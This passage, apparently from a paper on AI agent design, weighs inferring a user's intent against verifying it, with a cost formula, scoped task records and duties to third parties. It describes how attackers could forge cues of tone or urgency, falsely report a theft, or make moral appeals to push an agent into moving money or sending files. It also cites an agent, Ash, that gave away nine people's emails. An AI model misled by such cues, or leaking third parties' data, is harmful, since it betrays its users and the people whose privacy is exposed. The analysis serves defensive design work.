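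Under agency law, an agent's authority can end when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to its acting, even if the principal hasn't said so. Kolt discusses this rule as one of the ways an agency relationship can end. An AI agent following it would suspend dangerous actions once there was good evidence of a theft. However, the rule doesn't define good evidence, and a prankster could try to trigger it by falsely reporting a theft.

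### Inference that limits and inference that grants

The cases suggest that the dispute over inference and verification is partly about what an agent may do on the basis of each. Forged cues are most dangerous when they give someone new authority. If the agent may use inference only to decide when to pause or ask, a forged cue can waste time and block legitimate work, but it can't get the agent to move money or release a file.

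A strict design would therefore require verification for every grant of authority and let the agent use inference only to decide when to hold back. This would give up the main benefit of inference, which is handling requests that nobody foresaw. For example, a programmer who never mentioned the project's formatting rules still wants the agent to follow them.

A rough calculation shows when guessing is reasonable. Suppose q is the probability that the user really wants an action, B is the benefit if so, and L is the loss if not. Acting without asking is better than doing nothing when

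qB > (1 − q)L

which is the same as q > L/(B + L). If a mistake would cost as much as a correct guess would gain, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure. If a mistake would cost 100 times as much, it needs to be more than 99% sure. Asking the user is better than guessing when the cost of the question is less than (1 − q)L, assuming that the user answers correctly.

The formula supports OpenAI's advice to follow instructions that are clearly intended and carry little risk. It also shows that an attacker would target q, which the agent estimates from cues such as tone, timing and apparent purpose. Forging those cues raises the estimate while the true probability stays near zero. L is easier to protect because ordinary software can classify actions in advance, separating those that are easy to undo, such as formatting a file in a project with saved earlier versions, from those that are not,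 such as paying a supplier. The agent could then guess freely about actions in the first group, while the software required verified approval for the second. If the model also judged which actions were risky, an attacker could try to persuade it that a risky action was safe.

Verification, by contrast, can show that the owner typed "clean up my email" but not whether the owner meant to delete receipts. Stronger authentication doesn't help, because the doubt is about what the instruction covers, not who gave it.

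OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a proposal that would combine the two approaches. Before a complex task, the agent and the user agree on a scope, which the system records in a form that software can check. The record covers the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest finishing time. In one example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent infers that the user would prefer non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, and any subagents must work within it.

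For Project X, the record might allow one mail search and one email to the manager, with no attachments, within an hour. It would not allow a request to send the budget to a contractor. The agent would infer a first draft of the record, which the user could correct, and the draft would become a limit once the user's confirmation was verified. As in plan-then-execute, the agent should write the draft before it reads any emails, and software should enforce the result.

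The scope can't cover every case in advance, and users may approve it as carelessly as they approve other requests. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, but that doesn't show they would notice when an inferred scope is too broad.

### People who can't give the agent orders

An agent can have duties to people it shouldn't obey. The nine people whose emails Ash gave away had no authority over Ash, but their privacy still mattered. Anthropic's constitution explicitly distinguishes between the principals Claude should help and others whose interests it should also give weight to, such as third parties in the conversation. OpenAI likewise wanted its models to choose actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users.

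Verification does not cover such people. Suppose the authenticated owner tells the agent to forward a colleague's email about an illness to the whole department. The owner has the right to use the mailbox, but the colleague wrote the message in confidence. A permitted-reader label would exclude the department, but Costa and colleagues' email policy would still allow the request if it was made in a trusted context. Someone has to decide whether the owner may override the label, and checking the owner's credentials cannot answer that question.

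Agency law gives partial guidance. Kolt cites the view that agents should deal honestly with third parties as well as with their principals, and notes that trustees with several beneficiaries may have to treat them impartially. But loyalty to one person can harm others. For example, an agent that runs an online shop might raise its owner's profits by charging some customers unfairly. Kolt therefore rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal for AI agents, and leaves open whose interests they should serve when users, companies and the public disagree. The same problem arises in a price negotiation if one company provides both the buyer's agent and the seller's agent.

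Attackers can also exploit an agent's concern for third parties, for example by claiming that a stranger will suffer unless the agent sends a file at once. OpenAI tells its models not to let moral appeals in lower-ranked text change how they apply higher-ranked rules. It also forbids them to enforce the law or report wrongdoing on their own initiative. An agent can still respect a third party by declining to act or by telling its owner about the problem. That is enough for the colleague's medical email, which the agent can question before sending. It is less satisfactory when the harm is already under way, for example if the agent has posted someone's home address in a public channel and the owner is asleep. The person affected has no authority to order a deletion, and waiting for the owner could do more damage than obeying a stranger. A designer can prepare for this by letting anyone ask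 the agent to hide its own posts until the owner has reviewed them, because a false request would then only keep a post hidden for a few hours.
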